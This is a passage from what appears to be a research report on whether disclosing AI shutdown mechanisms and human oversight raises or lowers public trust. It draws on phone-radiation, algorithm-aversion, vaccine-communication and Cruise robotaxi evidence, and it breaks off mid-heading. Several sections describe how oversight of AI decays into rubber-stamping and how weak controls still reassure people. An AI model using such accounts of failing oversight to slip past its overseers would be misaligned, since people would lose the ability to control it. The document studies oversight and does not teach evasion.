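People who read about precautions rate the technology as somewhat riskier, but they don't seem to be alarmed. Boehmert, Wiedemann and colleagues (2017), in *The Effects of Precautionary Messages about Electromagnetic Fields from Mobile Phones*, measured how anxious 298 students felt after reading about precautions and found them no more anxious than students who had not. Boehmert, Verrender and colleagues (2018), in *Does precautionary information about electromagnetic fields trigger nocebo responses?*, exposed people to a sham Wi-Fi signal and found that those who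 had read about precautions did not have more symptoms than those who had not.

### What happens to trust

The results for trust differ from those for perceived risk. In the second Innsbruck experiment, people who read about residents having a say were less confident that the public's health was protected (p = 0.021). Their confidence was about half a standard deviation lower, but with 84 participants the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9 standard deviations. The Swiss experiment of 2006 found no improvement in trust. In his review, Böhmert counted it as finding no effect at all and called the evidence on trust inconclusive.

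The German and Greek studies are far larger. In the 2026 study, trust in the radiation protection authorities averaged 4.44 after the basic text, 4.42 after simple advice and 4.37 after the longer explanation. These differences are well within chance. In the 2025 study, trust was slightly higher in both countries among people who had read about precautions, but again not significantly. These samples are big enough to rule out a fall in trust like the one in Innsbruck, at least for this kind of message.

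The experiments show that a message can make people think a technology is more dangerous without making them trust the institution that sent it less. This is so even though people who trust the authorities more tend to see less risk (the correlation between trust and worry in the 2026 study was −0.29).

Böhmert describes an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues in which trust and reassurance diverged even more clearly. People who read how to reduce their exposure rated the information as more trustworthy and useful than people who read basic or technical facts rated theirs. But more of them became more worried about phones than in the group that read basic facts, and they were less willing to have a base station near their homes.

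Trust in a frontier developer might respond differently. The German and Greek texts came from a fictional "radiation protection agency", so that participants would have no earlier opinion of the source. The agency was also a public authority rather than a company selling phones. AI developers have reputations, mostly poor ones, and they profit from the product they describe.

### Why a precaution might raise perceived risk

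Wiedemann and Schütz proposed that people treat a precaution as "a cue that the risk might be real". People who take a precaution usually have a reason, and they may know something that others don't. Someone who moves to a new street and sees bars on every ground-floor window will suspect that there are burglars in the area, even if the estate agent said it was safe.

One result from Innsbruck fits this explanation well. Half the participants also read that some scientists saw substantial uncertainty about whether current protection was sufficient. The sentence about a precaution affected how threatened participants felt, but this one did not. People may have learned more from what someone had done or demanded than from a statement of doubt, although Wiedemann and Schütz thought the sentence about uncertainty might have been too weak.

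The Australian experiment provides further support. Some participants read an explanation of how well the precautions worked, including that holding a phone five centimeters from the ear cuts exposure by 89%. The explanation increased their faith in the precautions, as the researchers had hoped. But they also rated phones as more dangerous for people who took no precautions, at 5.05 compared with 4.55 among participants who read the advice without the explanation (a difference of 0.33 standard deviations). Their rating of the danger for people who took precautions barely changed. Learning that a precaution removes nearly all of an exposure may make the exposure seem more worth removing.

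Another possible explanation is that people notice a contradiction between "the limits are safe" and "here is how to protect yourself", and become suspicious. In British focus groups described by Boehmert and colleagues, one participant said of the authorities, "I'm sure they know more than they're letting on". But when the Australian researchers added a paragraph explaining that the advice was for people who were concerned regardless of the science, it made no difference. In both German and Greek studies, people who read the advice rated the text as more consistent.

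Reading more about radiation may also make people think harder about it, whatever the text contains. Boehmert, Verrender and colleagues mention an experiment in which brochures about phone radiation raised perceived risk whether or not they recommended precautions. This could account for some of the effect of the longer explanations, but it is a poor explanation for the Innsbruck result, where the precaution was a single sentence. The most convincing explanation is still that people take the precaution as a cue that there is danger. However, this is inferred from ratings of danger, since Wiedemann and Schütz did not ask participants what they had concluded from the precaution.

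### One announcement and two audiences

If a precaution is a cue, the same announcement can reassure one person and alarm another, even when both reason correctly. The following example uses invented numbers to show how.

Suppose people think that 10% of AI systems are dangerous, and that developers fit a shutdown switch to 90% of dangerous systems and 30% of safe ones. Of 1,000 systems, 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and 270 of the 900 safe ones would have a switch, so 90 of the 360 systems with a switch would be dangerous. Learning that a system has a switch would therefore raise the probability that it is dangerous from 10% to 25%.

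The switch also protects people by cutting a dangerous system's chance of doing harm from 50% to 10%. Safe systems do no harm.

Suppose Ruth and Daniel both read that a new AI system has a switch. Ruth had never considered that an AI system might have one. Daniel follows the industry and already expected switches in the proportions above.

| | Expected harm before the news | Expected harm after the news |
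|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 10% × 50% = 5% | 25% × 10% = 2.5% |
| Daniel | (9% × 10%) + (1% × 50%) = 1.4% | 25% × 10% = 2.5% |

The announcement reassures Ruth and alarms Daniel, though they end up with the same opinion. Ruth has learned that the system is more likely to be dangerous, but also that someone can stop it, and for her the protection outweighs the bad news. Daniel already assumed that most dangerous systems have a shutdown switch, so he mainly learns that this system is the kind developers tend to think needs one.

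The result depends on how well the switch works and how selectively developers install it. If the switch cut the probability of harm only to 20%, Ruth's estimate would stay at 5% and she would not be reassured. If developers fitted switches to more than about 61% of safe systems, Daniel would be reassured, because he could no longer infer much danger from a switch. If a law required a switch on every system, he could infer nothing about a system's danger from its having one.

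The example also shows why the wording of the question matters. If a researcher asked Ruth or Daniel how likely the system would be to do harm without its switch, both would raise their answer from 5% to 12.5%. Asked about the same system with its switch, they would raise it only from 1% to 2.5%. Similarly, in the phone experiments, the perceived danger of taking no precautions rose clearly, while the perceived danger after taking them rose little or not at all.

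It may also explain the Innsbruck result. Participants read about precautions in Switzerland, or precautions that someone else wanted, so they had a sign of danger but no added protection. Ruth would be in a similar position if she learned that developers had thought a system needed a switch but had not installed one, and her estimate would rise to 12.5%.

In Nielsen's experiment, about 35% of participants were more concerned after a precautionary message, roughly half were unmoved, and the rest were less concerned. The British focus groups suggest that reactions vary with prior concern. People who had paid little attention to the risk took some reassurance from the government's precautions, while people who were already concerned tended to have concerns about the precautions too. This resembles the difference between Ruth and Daniel, although focus groups are too small to establish how common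 each reaction is.

The evidence on how different recipients react is otherwise inconsistent. In the 2025 study, the advice increased worry among Germans who often thought about phone radiation but not among those who rarely did. This again fits the example, but the researchers had predicted the reverse and found no such pattern in Greece. Böhmert found that precautions raised perceived risk mainly among people who were not anxious by temperament. Perhaps anxious people had already assumed that the technology was risky. Among the students in the 2017 study, the role of anxiety also differed between men and women, so basing a communication strategy on anxiety would be unwise.

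### What carries over to AI

Phone radiation was a doubtful hazard that most people rarely thought about, so a precaution could be the most striking evidence of danger they had come across. Many people already fear AI, so they learn less about its danger from hearing about a switch. If Ruth and Daniel had started out believing that 60% of AI systems were dangerous, the announcement would have cut Ruth's expected harm from 30% to about 8.2%. Even Daniel's would have fallen slightly, from 8.4% to 8.2%.

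The German and Greek studies partly test this reasoning, because Greeks began far more worried than Germans (an average of 4.30 against 2.55 in the 2026 study). If prior fear protects people against the alarm effect, Greeks should have reacted less. They did in the 2025 study, but in the 2026 study the advice significantly raised the perceived danger of taking no precautions in both countries. Prior fear may weaken the alarm effect, but these studies show no sign that it turns the effect into reassurance.

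Böhmert's meta-analysis included only messages that described the harm as unproven, and left out advice about reducing a risk presented as real. There is more evidence that AI systems sometimes need stopping. OpenAI announced its 35-second stop after the July breakout, so readers already had evidence that something could go wrong. In this respect AI is closer to nuclear power and chemicals, whose hazards are well established.

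A developer's shutdown mechanism may alarm people more than the precautions in the recent phone studies did, because the public can neither operate nor choose it. The phone studies gave people something they could do themselves, and in the 2026 study this made them more confident that they could reduce their own exposure (5.08 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.54). Eggeling-Böcker and colleagues suspect that this is why their results were milder than those of the early studies, in which institutions mostly took or proposed the precautions, though their studies didn't compare the two kinds directly. The risk consultant Peter Sandman made a similar argument in *Because People Are Concerned*, an essay that the phone company Vodafone commissioned in 2003. He thought that offering worried people a choice of voluntary steps would reassure them, while precautions taken by governments would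 more often alarm them. He based this mainly on experience and theory, having found little research.

A developer also knows more about its model than almost any outsider. If people suspect that health authorities "know more than they're letting on", they have better grounds to suspect it of the firm that built the system and tested it in private. The same precaution could therefore be a stronger cue of danger when it comes from an AI company. The precaution's name may matter too. Eggeling-Böcker and colleagues note that the early experiments asked about "electrosmog" and theirs about "electromagnetic fields", which may call up different associations. "Kill switch" and "shutdown mechanism" probably do too.

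The Australian result is the most relevant to developers who publish technical details. Engineers can use such details to judge a design, but other readers may mainly notice what the mechanism is meant to prevent. In Australia, the explanation made people more confident in the precautions, but it also made phones seem more dangerous without them. People did not think phones with the precautions were any safer than they had thought before.

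Participants in the experiments had to read the message, often with a timer that kept them on the page for 30 seconds, and answered questions immediately afterwards. Outside a study, most people would miss it. Böhmert reports that when Barnett and colleagues surveyed the British public in 2004 about a government leaflet on mobile phones, fewer than a third recognized its recommendations. An announcement from an AI developer may therefore do little to reassure or alarm people directly, unless the news media give it far more attention than the leaflet received.

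Announcing a precaution can also affect support for a project and perceived risk differently. Nielsen's participants became less willing to live near a base station after reading how to reduce their exposure, whereas guardrails made American voters more willing to accept a data center. The guardrails applied to the AI systems inside the data center, while precautions such as using a headset don't change the base station.

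## Does knowing that humans can override an AI raise trust in it?

People are more willing to use an AI system when they can override it themselves. Telling them that somebody else can override it raised trust in some studies and had almost no effect in others. Most of the relevant experiments involve forecasting tools, vehicles or government offices, and the human usually corrects single decisions instead of shutting down the whole system.

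### When the user holds the control

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) paid people to predict how real high school students had scored on a math test, based on nine facts about each student. Participants could use their own predictions or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. In the first study, with 288 people in a university laboratory, 32% chose the model when they could not change its predictions, and 76% chose it when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles.

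A second study, with 816 people online, tested how much control people needed in order to choose the model. Of those who could not change it, 47% chose it, compared with 70% of those who could. The size of the permitted change hardly mattered. Among people who could adjust the model by up to 10 percentiles, 71% chose it, as did 71% of those limited to 5 and 68% of those limited to 2. An adjustment of 2 percentiles corrects only about a ninth of the model's typical error.

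These figures measure use rather than trust. Dietvorst and colleagues also asked participants to rate their confidence in the model, and found no interesting differences between the groups in these two studies. The override made people much more willing to rely on the model without noticeably improving their opinion of it. In a third study, 818 people first had to use the model for ten predictions. Those who had been able to adjust it were more satisfied, more likely to believe that it was better than they were, and more likely to choose it again. Using a system with an override may therefore improve people's opinion of it, even if knowing about the override doesn't at first.

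Dietvorst and colleagues wanted to reduce "algorithm aversion", people's reluctance to rely on an algorithm once they know it makes mistakes. In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of experiments since 2020, Irlenbusch (2026) concludes that the evidence challenges simple accounts of this aversion. An override may therefore raise trust less when people are already happy to use a system. The task matters too. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) reports that the effect of letting users give feedback to a system depends on how subjective the system's task is.

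Stop buttons in vehicles are closer to a shutdown mechanism, but the evidence on them is weaker. In *Do you trust your autonomous vehicle?*, a study from Delft University of Technology, 36 people took three virtual-reality rides in a fully automated car. Control buttons significantly raised trust among participants who viewed them positively. This finding is close to circular, since people who like a button will probably also like the car that has it. It doesn't show whether adding buttons would raise passengers' trust on average.

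### When someone else holds the control

Most people affected by an AI system don't operate it. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) points out that research on human oversight usually focuses on the operator, such as a judge or caseworker, and neglects the person whose case is being decided. If a tax official can overrule the software, the taxpayer gains some protection but no control. A frontier developer's shutdown mechanism puts nearly everyone in the taxpayer's position, because only the company's staff can use it.

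In a 2021 paper, Naomi Aoki reported an online experiment in Japan that tested the assurance that "humans are still in the decision loop", a phrase from the paper's title. Aoki concluded that this assurance was important for public trust in AI.

In *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*, the Belgian researchers Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest found that telling people about human oversight made almost no difference to their trust in government AI projects or their support for them. The study described three uses of AI: spotting damaged roads, predicting tax fraud and tracking crowds at events. Some participants also read that humans would always be involved in decisions, and that civil servants who understood AI would thoroughly evaluate the results before anyone made a final decision.

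An earlier presentation of the research, *Considering fairness in a broader sense*, shows that the experiment had eight groups, covering every combination of messages about human involvement, fairness and technical security. Half of the groups therefore read about human involvement. Kleizen and colleagues report a figure of 597 for this experiment in a chart of participants' written comments. If that was the whole sample, they had about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.23 standard deviations, but could easily have missed one as small as those in the phone radiation experiments.

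People's existing beliefs predicted their answers far better than the messages did. Those who worried about privacy or reported discrimination trusted the projects less. One participant wrote that the authorities had withheld benefits because a computer had switched a date between the participant and their mother. Reading a paragraph about careful civil servants is unlikely to outweigh an experience like that.

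The message may also have addressed the wrong worry. Before reading it, all participants learned that independent experts had raised questions about privacy and data security, and that it was not always clear how the software reached its decisions. The government then promised human involvement "to prevent mistakes", but an official who checks for mistakes does not stop the government from collecting phone locations. Developers face the same problem, because a shutdown mechanism does not address people's worries about losing their jobs to AI.

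The assurance seems to work better when it bears directly on what people are judging. In *Ties of Trust* (2025), participants rated the accuracy of a tool that used a language model to analyze political speeches, and their ratings rose significantly when they learned that humans checked its output. But in one group, ratings did not rise when participants learned that the checkers were data journalists, probably because they doubted that anyone could judge political speech objectively. One participant said that "people cannot judge fully objectively". A human check reassures people only if they trust the human to do it well. The ratings concerned the tool's output, so they don't show what participants thought of the organization behind it.

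Passengers also seem to like having a trained person nearby. *A Wizard-of-Oz Shuttle as an Experimental Platform* describes earlier trials of automated shuttles on real roads with an operator on board. In interviews from one of them, passengers said they preferred having the operator there. Like an AI developer's engineers, the operator isn't employed by the people who rely on them. But passengers can see the operator, who would also be in any crash, while nobody outside an AI company can watch its engineers at work.

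*How to Demonstrate Trustworthy Use of AI in Public Services* (2026) lists human discretion in decisions among six practices that supported trust in a public agency's AI. The others include "radical honesty" and rigorous testing. Because the agency did all six, this case study can't show how much human discretion contributed.

### Trust in the company that makes the AI

The experiments above measured use of a system, or trust in a system or project. Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025) measured trust in companies in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*. They recruited 600 people in Singapore through Telegram groups and showed each person 40 short descriptions of AI companies, the first 13 for practice. The descriptions varied in five respects, and participants rated how much they trusted each company.

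| What the company does | Compared with | Change in grade |
|---|---|---|
| Fully explains how its AI works | No explanation | +1.82 |
| Partly explains how its AI works | No explanation | +0.87 |
| Envisions benefits for society and uses customer feedback | Neither | +1.52 |
| Follows international standards | Internal standards | +0.62 |
| Builds AI that copes with many complex environments | Only standard environments | +0.14 |

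The company with the worst description in every respect would get a grade of about 2.9, and the one with the best would get about 7.0. Full explanations accounted for more than two-fifths of that difference. In practice, a developer that published everything about its shutdown mechanism would probably benefit less than this, for two reasons.

Participants read dozens of descriptions in a row, so they almost certainly noticed that only some companies explained their technology. They may have felt they were supposed to reward those companies. Kleizen's participants each read about only one set of projects, as people normally do with news, and the added messages barely affected them.

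Participants also read only that the company provided explanations and never saw one, so the content couldn't confuse or frighten them. In the Australian phone experiment, people who read details of how well precautions worked rated phones without precautions as more dangerous. A reputation for openness may help a developer more than the details it publishes, at least among people who aren't engineers.

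Prissé and colleagues defined reliability as the range of environments an AI system could handle, and none of their descriptions mentioned an override, a shutdown mechanism or any other way to stop the technology. The small effect of reliability therefore doesn't mean that people are indifferent to safety.

### Efficient government and the feeling of lost control

Trust and a sense of control can also move in opposite directions. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, surveyed 1,198 people in the United Kingdom. Each read three descriptions of public services, covering taxes, welfare benefits and bail. In some versions, people did the work. In others, an AI system did it or helped, and the text described benefits such as faster decisions. Some of the AI versions also included a paragraph about drawbacks. After each description, participants rated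 from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the government and how much they felt that control was slipping away, using statements such as "decisions that affect my life are made by anonymous forces beyond my control".

The efficient AI raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also raised the feeling of lost control from 4.14 to 4.50. Some of the gain in trust may reflect an unattractive alternative, since the versions without AI described delays, tedious work and inconsistent decisions.

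Two of the versions with drawbacks described human oversight that was only nominal. In the tax version, a human auditor officially had to sign every assessment, but after staff cuts the auditors had too many to review and became "a mere rubber stamp". The welfare version was similar. The table gives the average ratings, calculated from the results for each service.

| Description | Trust, taxes | Lost control, taxes | Trust, welfare | Lost control, welfare |
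|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do the work | 3.31 | 3.98 | 2.97 | 4.24 |
| Efficient AI | 3.72 | 4.33 | 3.64 | 4.47 |
| Efficient AI with oversight only on paper | 2.74 | 5.42 | 2.77 | 5.38 |

Wuttke and colleagues compared every version with the one in which people did the work. Relative to that version, paper oversight reduced trust by 0.57 points in the tax case and by 0.20 in the welfare case, but only the first drop was statistically significant. The comparison with the efficient AI is more relevant here, because the two texts differed only in the added paragraph. That paragraph reduced trust by about one point in the tax case and 0.9 in the welfare case, which cancelled the entire gain from efficiency.

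The paragraph describing the rubber stamp also gave people other reasons to object. It said that an AI system handled the first round of appeals, and the tax version ended by calling the result a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". No version described an official with enough time to check the AI's work properly. The experiment therefore shows that people object to a service with sham oversight, but it doesn't show whether they would respond favorably to real oversight.

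### The false assurance objection

Many researchers think that human auditors are typically overwhelmed. According to *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), Green argued in 2022 that policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms work as rubber stamps in practice. If so, announcing that humans are in charge does harm when people believe it, because they will rely on a check that nobody really performs.

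*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains how oversight decays. Someone who must approve every decision starts approving them without checking when there are too many. Someone who only watches for exceptions gradually stops paying attention. A manager who reviews overall performance notices harm to individuals late. The human still remains formally responsible, so the arrangement looks the same from outside as one that works.

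Even compulsory checks don't make everyone cautious. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a tool for reviewing scientific literature with mandatory checkpoints for its users. After a short session, 22 of 63 participants still gave a 4 or 5 for their trust in AI summaries that nobody had checked further. The study measured stated trust rather than behavior, but a checkpoint achieves little if the person doing the check already trusts the answer.

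Dietvorst's second study is some of the best evidence for the objection, although it had a different purpose. People found a model they could adjust by 2 percentiles about as attractive as one they could adjust by 10. If the public reacts to shutdown mechanisms in the same way, a weak mechanism will reassure people nearly as well as an effective one.

The most effective oversight may not be the most popular. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* cites a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, who made people decide for themselves before seeing the AI's recommendation. This reduced over-reliance, but people preferred and trusted designs that didn't require it. A company that chose safeguards by asking users which they trusted most could end up with less effective ones.

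Defenders of human oversight reply that these are failures of design. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends matching the type of oversight to the stakes, with individual approval only for large sums or vulnerable people, so that reviewers have fewer cases to check. Reviewers who watch for exceptions need a signal that separates harmful actions from merely unusual ones, and those who review performance need a record of what the system did. This is a good answer to the claim that oversight can't work, but it also implies that the bare statement "a human is in charge" deserves little trust, because the statement leaves out how many cases reviewers handle and what signals and records they have.

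Weak control can still do good when it persuades people to rely on something better than their own judgment. In Dietvorst's experiments, people who could adjust the model made more accurate predictions than those who couldn't, mainly because more of them used the model. But this is a poor defense of a weak shutdown mechanism, which is supposed to help when relying on the AI has become dangerous.

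A developer could also argue that stopping a system is unlike approving thousands of tax bills, because engineers don't have to second-guess routine decisions and can rehearse and time a shutdown. That is true of the mechanism, but somebody or something still has to notice the problem and act, which took far longer than 35 seconds in OpenAI's September incident. The company's 30-minute rule for alerts sensibly protects against inattention, because doubt leads to a stop, but staff who see many false alerts could still start dismissing them out of habit.

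The objection is therefore strongest against treating public trust as evidence that a safeguard works. A developer can answer it with test results and staffing details, but not with a poll showing that people liked its announcement.

### What the experiments can stand in for

No published experiment appears to have tested how people react when a frontier developer discloses its shutdown mechanism. Recent work on AI regulation hasn't tested this either. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people to choose between pairs of proposed rules. The rules varied in whether they promoted safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote them, and whether they were national or international. Researchers could easily add a required shutdown mechanism to a study like this, but the study would measure political support rather than trust in a developer.

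For now, which study is most relevant depends on the audience. A customer who runs an AI agent and can stop it at any time is like Dietvorst's forecasters, and will probably use the agent more because of the stop button. Someone who reads in the news that OpenAI can halt its research models within 35 seconds is more like the Belgians who read about careful civil servants, so the news will probably do little for that person's trust. A company might do worse than the Belgian government if people doubt its word, or better if they had assumed it had no safeguards. Prissé's results suggest that a reputation for openness helps a company, but they probably overstate how much.

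These experiments are least informative about the alarm effect. Dietvorst, Kleizen, Prissé and Wuttke measured use, trust, support or control, but did not report whether an override made AI seem more dangerous. Their examples also involved familiar mistakes, such as a bad forecast or a wrong tax bill. People already know that tax offices make mistakes, so they learn little about the danger of AI from hearing that an official checks for them. They may learn much more from hearing that a company needs to be able to shut down its own model within seconds.

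## What happens to trust when a disclosed safeguard is imperfect or fails?

Organizations that admit a safeguard's weaknesses in advance usually lose little trust and may gain some. They tend to lose more when they promise too much and the public later finds out. Most of the experimental evidence concerns COVID-19 vaccines, which governments recommended knowing they didn't protect everyone and could have side effects.

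### Admitting weaknesses in advance

*Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with more than 13,000 people, half American and half Danish. Some read vague, reassuring messages about a vaccine. Others read specific messages that disclosed either its good features or its bad ones. Disclosing the bad features made people less willing to take the vaccine but raised their trust in the health authorities. The vague messages didn't make people more willing to take it, and they lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. With so many participants, even a small change would be statistically significant, so the gain in trust may have been small.

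Petersen argues in Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* that people who get vague information suspect that someone is misleading them. Authorities can discuss a specific side effect with people who hesitate to get vaccinated because they have read about it, but it is harder to answer people who hesitate because they suspect a cover-up.

Trust and acceptance moved in opposite directions here, and the same could happen with AI. A developer that published how often its shutdown mechanism failed in tests might convince people that it was honest but discourage some of them from using its product.

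A British trial in April 2021 found no such trade-off between candor and credibility. Researchers rewrote messages urging vaccination to give the risks, benefits and uncertainties instead. According to a summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, readers found the balanced version no less trustworthy, and those who were neutral or negative about the vaccine found it slightly more trustworthy. Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, so a developer's audience probably includes many similarly unconvinced people.

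### Why disclosing AI use has the opposite effect

People who admit to using AI in their work lose others' trust. Schilke and Reimann tested this in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, described in *Being honest about using AI can backfire on your credibility* (2025). According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it. People who knew AI well and used it frequently reacted the same way.

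In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to legitimacy, meaning whether people see a way of working as proper. Neither rewording the disclosure nor making it compulsory prevented the loss. However, not every kind of disclosure may have this effect. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared ways of telling readers that a journalist had used AI and found that only some reduced trust.

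These results are compatible with the vaccine study because the studies compared disclosure with different alternatives. A student who hears nothing about AI assumes the professor read the essay, so disclosure removes a favorable assumption. Someone who reads a vague message about a new vaccine already knows vaccines can have side effects, and may notice that the message doesn't mention any.

The disclosures also reflected differently on the people making them. A health authority didn't make the vaccine, so a side effect is hardly a sign of its incompetence, whereas the professor chose to use AI. A developer is more like the professor in this respect because it built the shutdown mechanism, so admitting the mechanism's flaws may make it seem somewhat less competent.

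How disclosing an imperfect safeguard affects trust in a developer depends partly on what people already assume. People who assume a company can turn off its own model will be unpleasantly surprised to learn that this might take hours, while those who already doubt it will mainly learn that the company is willing to disclose the limitation.

In an article for the University of Arizona, Schilke and Reimann write that their findings suggest people who stay silent and are exposed later lose even more trust than people who disclose.

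### When contrary news arrives

Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues tested what happens when a confident announcement turns out to be wrong in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (2022). In November 2020, they asked 328 British adults to imagine a government representative announcing a new vaccine. One group read that the vaccine was 60% effective and that the government would be able to lift restrictions. The other read that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise estimate, and that the government might be able to lift restrictions. Both groups then read that, according to the most reliable research, the vaccine was closer to 40% effective.

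The table shows the gap between the two groups' average ratings, in standard deviations. After the contrary research, the group that had read the uncertain announcement gave higher ratings on every measure.

| Rating | Gap after the announcement | Gap after the contrary research |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the representative | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| Confidence in the representative | 0.01 | 0.38 |
| Perceived effectiveness of the vaccine | 0.01 | 0.22 |
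| Intention to be vaccinated | 0.01 | 0.20 |

People who read the confident announcement trusted the representative no more at the start than people who read the uncertain one, and they trusted the representative less by the end. At that point, the average reader of the uncertain announcement was more trusting than about 63% of those who had read the confident one. The difference in intention to be vaccinated was smaller and not quite statistically significant (p = 0.072).

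The uncertain announcement was also too optimistic, since the true figure of 40% was below its range of 50% to 70%. Admitting uncertainty still seems to have protected the representative. But the announcements differed in several ways, so the protection may have come from the range, the explanation of why the data were imprecise, or the more cautious statement about restrictions. The participants also had little trust in the government's handling of the pandemic to begin with (an average of 2.13 out of 5). A more trusting audience might have trusted the confident announcement more, but developers don't have a trusting audience either.

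In a similar experiment, Stedtnitz and colleagues found that reporting uncertainty about a vaccine's safety and effectiveness did not significantly reduce people's confidence in the first reports.

Research in other fields is less consistent. Batteux and colleagues describe a study in which investors lost trust in financial forecasters who were wrong without admitting any uncertainty, but did not withdraw their money. Customers might similarly keep using a chatbot while trusting its maker less. In geology, researchers found no evidence that admitting uncertainty protected forecasters after an unlikely event.

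Vague admissions may also do harm. In an earlier vaccine experiment, people who read statements such as "we are not sure exactly how effective it will be" trusted the communicator less and were less willing to be vaccinated. So a developer would probably do better to report that its mechanism stopped 48 of 50 test runs within a minute than to say that it may not always work.

The doubts a developer discloses also have to be genuine. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its information on vaccines and autism to stress uncertainty, although the research is fairly clear. The University of Copenhagen (2026) describes an experiment in which nearly 3,000 Americans read different versions of this information. According to LISAvienna, the researchers concluded that the CDC's current message mainly creates unwarranted doubt and undermines trust in health authorities.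 A developer has no reason to exaggerate the flaws of a well-tested mechanism to seem honest.

### Is trust easier to lose than to gain?

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993) that trust is easier to lose than to gain, which he called the asymmetry principle. In a study he described, 103 college students imagined that there was a large nuclear power plant in their community. They read 45 invented news items about how it was run and rated how strongly each would raise or lower their trust in the management. Their ratings showed that bad news would affect their trust far more than good news.

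The only good news that had a substantial effect was that a board of local citizens and environmentalists would monitor the plant and have legal authority to shut it down.

Slovic gave several reasons for the asymmetry. People notice an accident or a lie because it is a distinct event, but they hardly notice a year of safe operation. They also tend to find sources of bad news more credible than sources of good news. Once people distrust an organization, they avoid it or interpret its actions as confirming their distrust.

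The students predicted their own reactions, which may differ from their real ones. The good and bad items also weren't equally important, since an accident is a bigger event than a safety inspection. A fairer comparison would use two outcomes of the same event, such as a shutdown drill succeeding or failing.

Even then, people who reasoned perfectly would show some asymmetry. Suppose that good shutdown mechanisms work 95% of the time and poor ones 50% of the time. Someone who is 80% sure that a company's mechanism is good should be 88% sure after a successful drill, but only 29% sure after a failed one. The success adds little because the person expected it. Someone who starts out only 20% sure should rise to 32% after a success and fall to 2% after a failure. By this reasoning, a company that few people trust has less to lose from a failure (18 points rather than 51) and slightly more to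 gain from a success (12 points rather than 8).

This assumes that trusting and skeptical people interpret a drill the same way, which they probably don't. *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004) surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Bad news again affected trust more than good news, but people's existing attitudes shaped how they interpreted the same event. Someone who already dislikes genetically modified food will find bad news about it easy to believe, so some of the apparent fragility of trust may come from opinions that were already unfavorable.

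Other studies found that both factors matter. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys in which people's reactions depended on whether the news was good or bad and on how much they already trusted the nuclear power or food industry. In *A Psychological Approach to Understanding*, Eiser and White (2005) found a bias toward negative news and greater trust in news that fit people's prior attitudes.

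Skeptics may dismiss a developer's successful drill as publicity, particularly if the developer ran the drill itself and could have hidden a failure. They would have less reason to doubt a failure that the developer reported. A developer that publishes the results of every drill, including the failures, gives them a better reason to believe the successes.

### How Cruise lost its permits

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, lost its California permits in October 2023, after one of its cars injured a pedestrian and the company gave regulators an incomplete account. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, a car with a human driver threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise vehicle in San Francisco on 2 October. The Cruise vehicle ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that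 she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

Pulling over was also a safeguard, which Cruise said was meant to avoid causing further safety problems on the road, in a statement quoted by CalMatters (2023). The first stop worked, but the vehicle then pulled over based on a mistaken assessment of the situation, which made the accident worse.

The next morning, Cruise employees described the crash to the federal road safety agency without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video, but technical difficulties kept the part with the dragging from playing. Cruise's written report that afternoon also left out the dragging. The company gave the agency the full video the same day, but did not correct its account in a report submitted ten days after the crash.

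California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public deployment on 24 October 2023. The DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives several grounds, including that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver on board. The Washington Times (2023) reported that the state's Public Utilities Commission soon withdrew its permit as well, about three months after approving the driverless taxi service.

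The DMV said it had learned about the dragging only from another government agency, according to Luu's summary of an investigation for the boards of Cruise and General Motors. Cruise maintained that it had shown officials the full video on 3 October. CalMatters reported that the California Highway Patrol sided with the DMV.

The fines were small by comparison. Fortune (2023) reported that the Public Utilities Commission might seek around $1.5 million, but Cruise settled in March 2024 for $112,500. The Drive's *GM's Cruise Will Pay a Measly $112K* explains that this was $7,500 for each day Cruise withheld the video, or 15 days in total. Cruise also agreed to report monthly on every time one of its cars entered a "minimal risk condition", a fallback such as stopping, and then obstructed traffic. In effect, the state now required Cruise to disclose when it used a safeguard and traffic was blocked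 as a result. In the federal case, Cruise admitted submitting a false report and agreed to pay $500,000. Prosecutors deferred the criminal charge for three years on condition that the company cooperated and improved its compliance.

Cruise might have lost its permits even if it had been candid from the first day, because the DMV also judged its vehicles unsafe. The fines are clearer evidence that concealment hurt the company, since both were for withholding or misreporting information. Cruise faced the federal charge even though it had handed over the video, because its written account was false. An AI developer could make the same mistake by releasing detailed logs with a summary that leaves out a failed shutdown.

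### Waymo's remote staff

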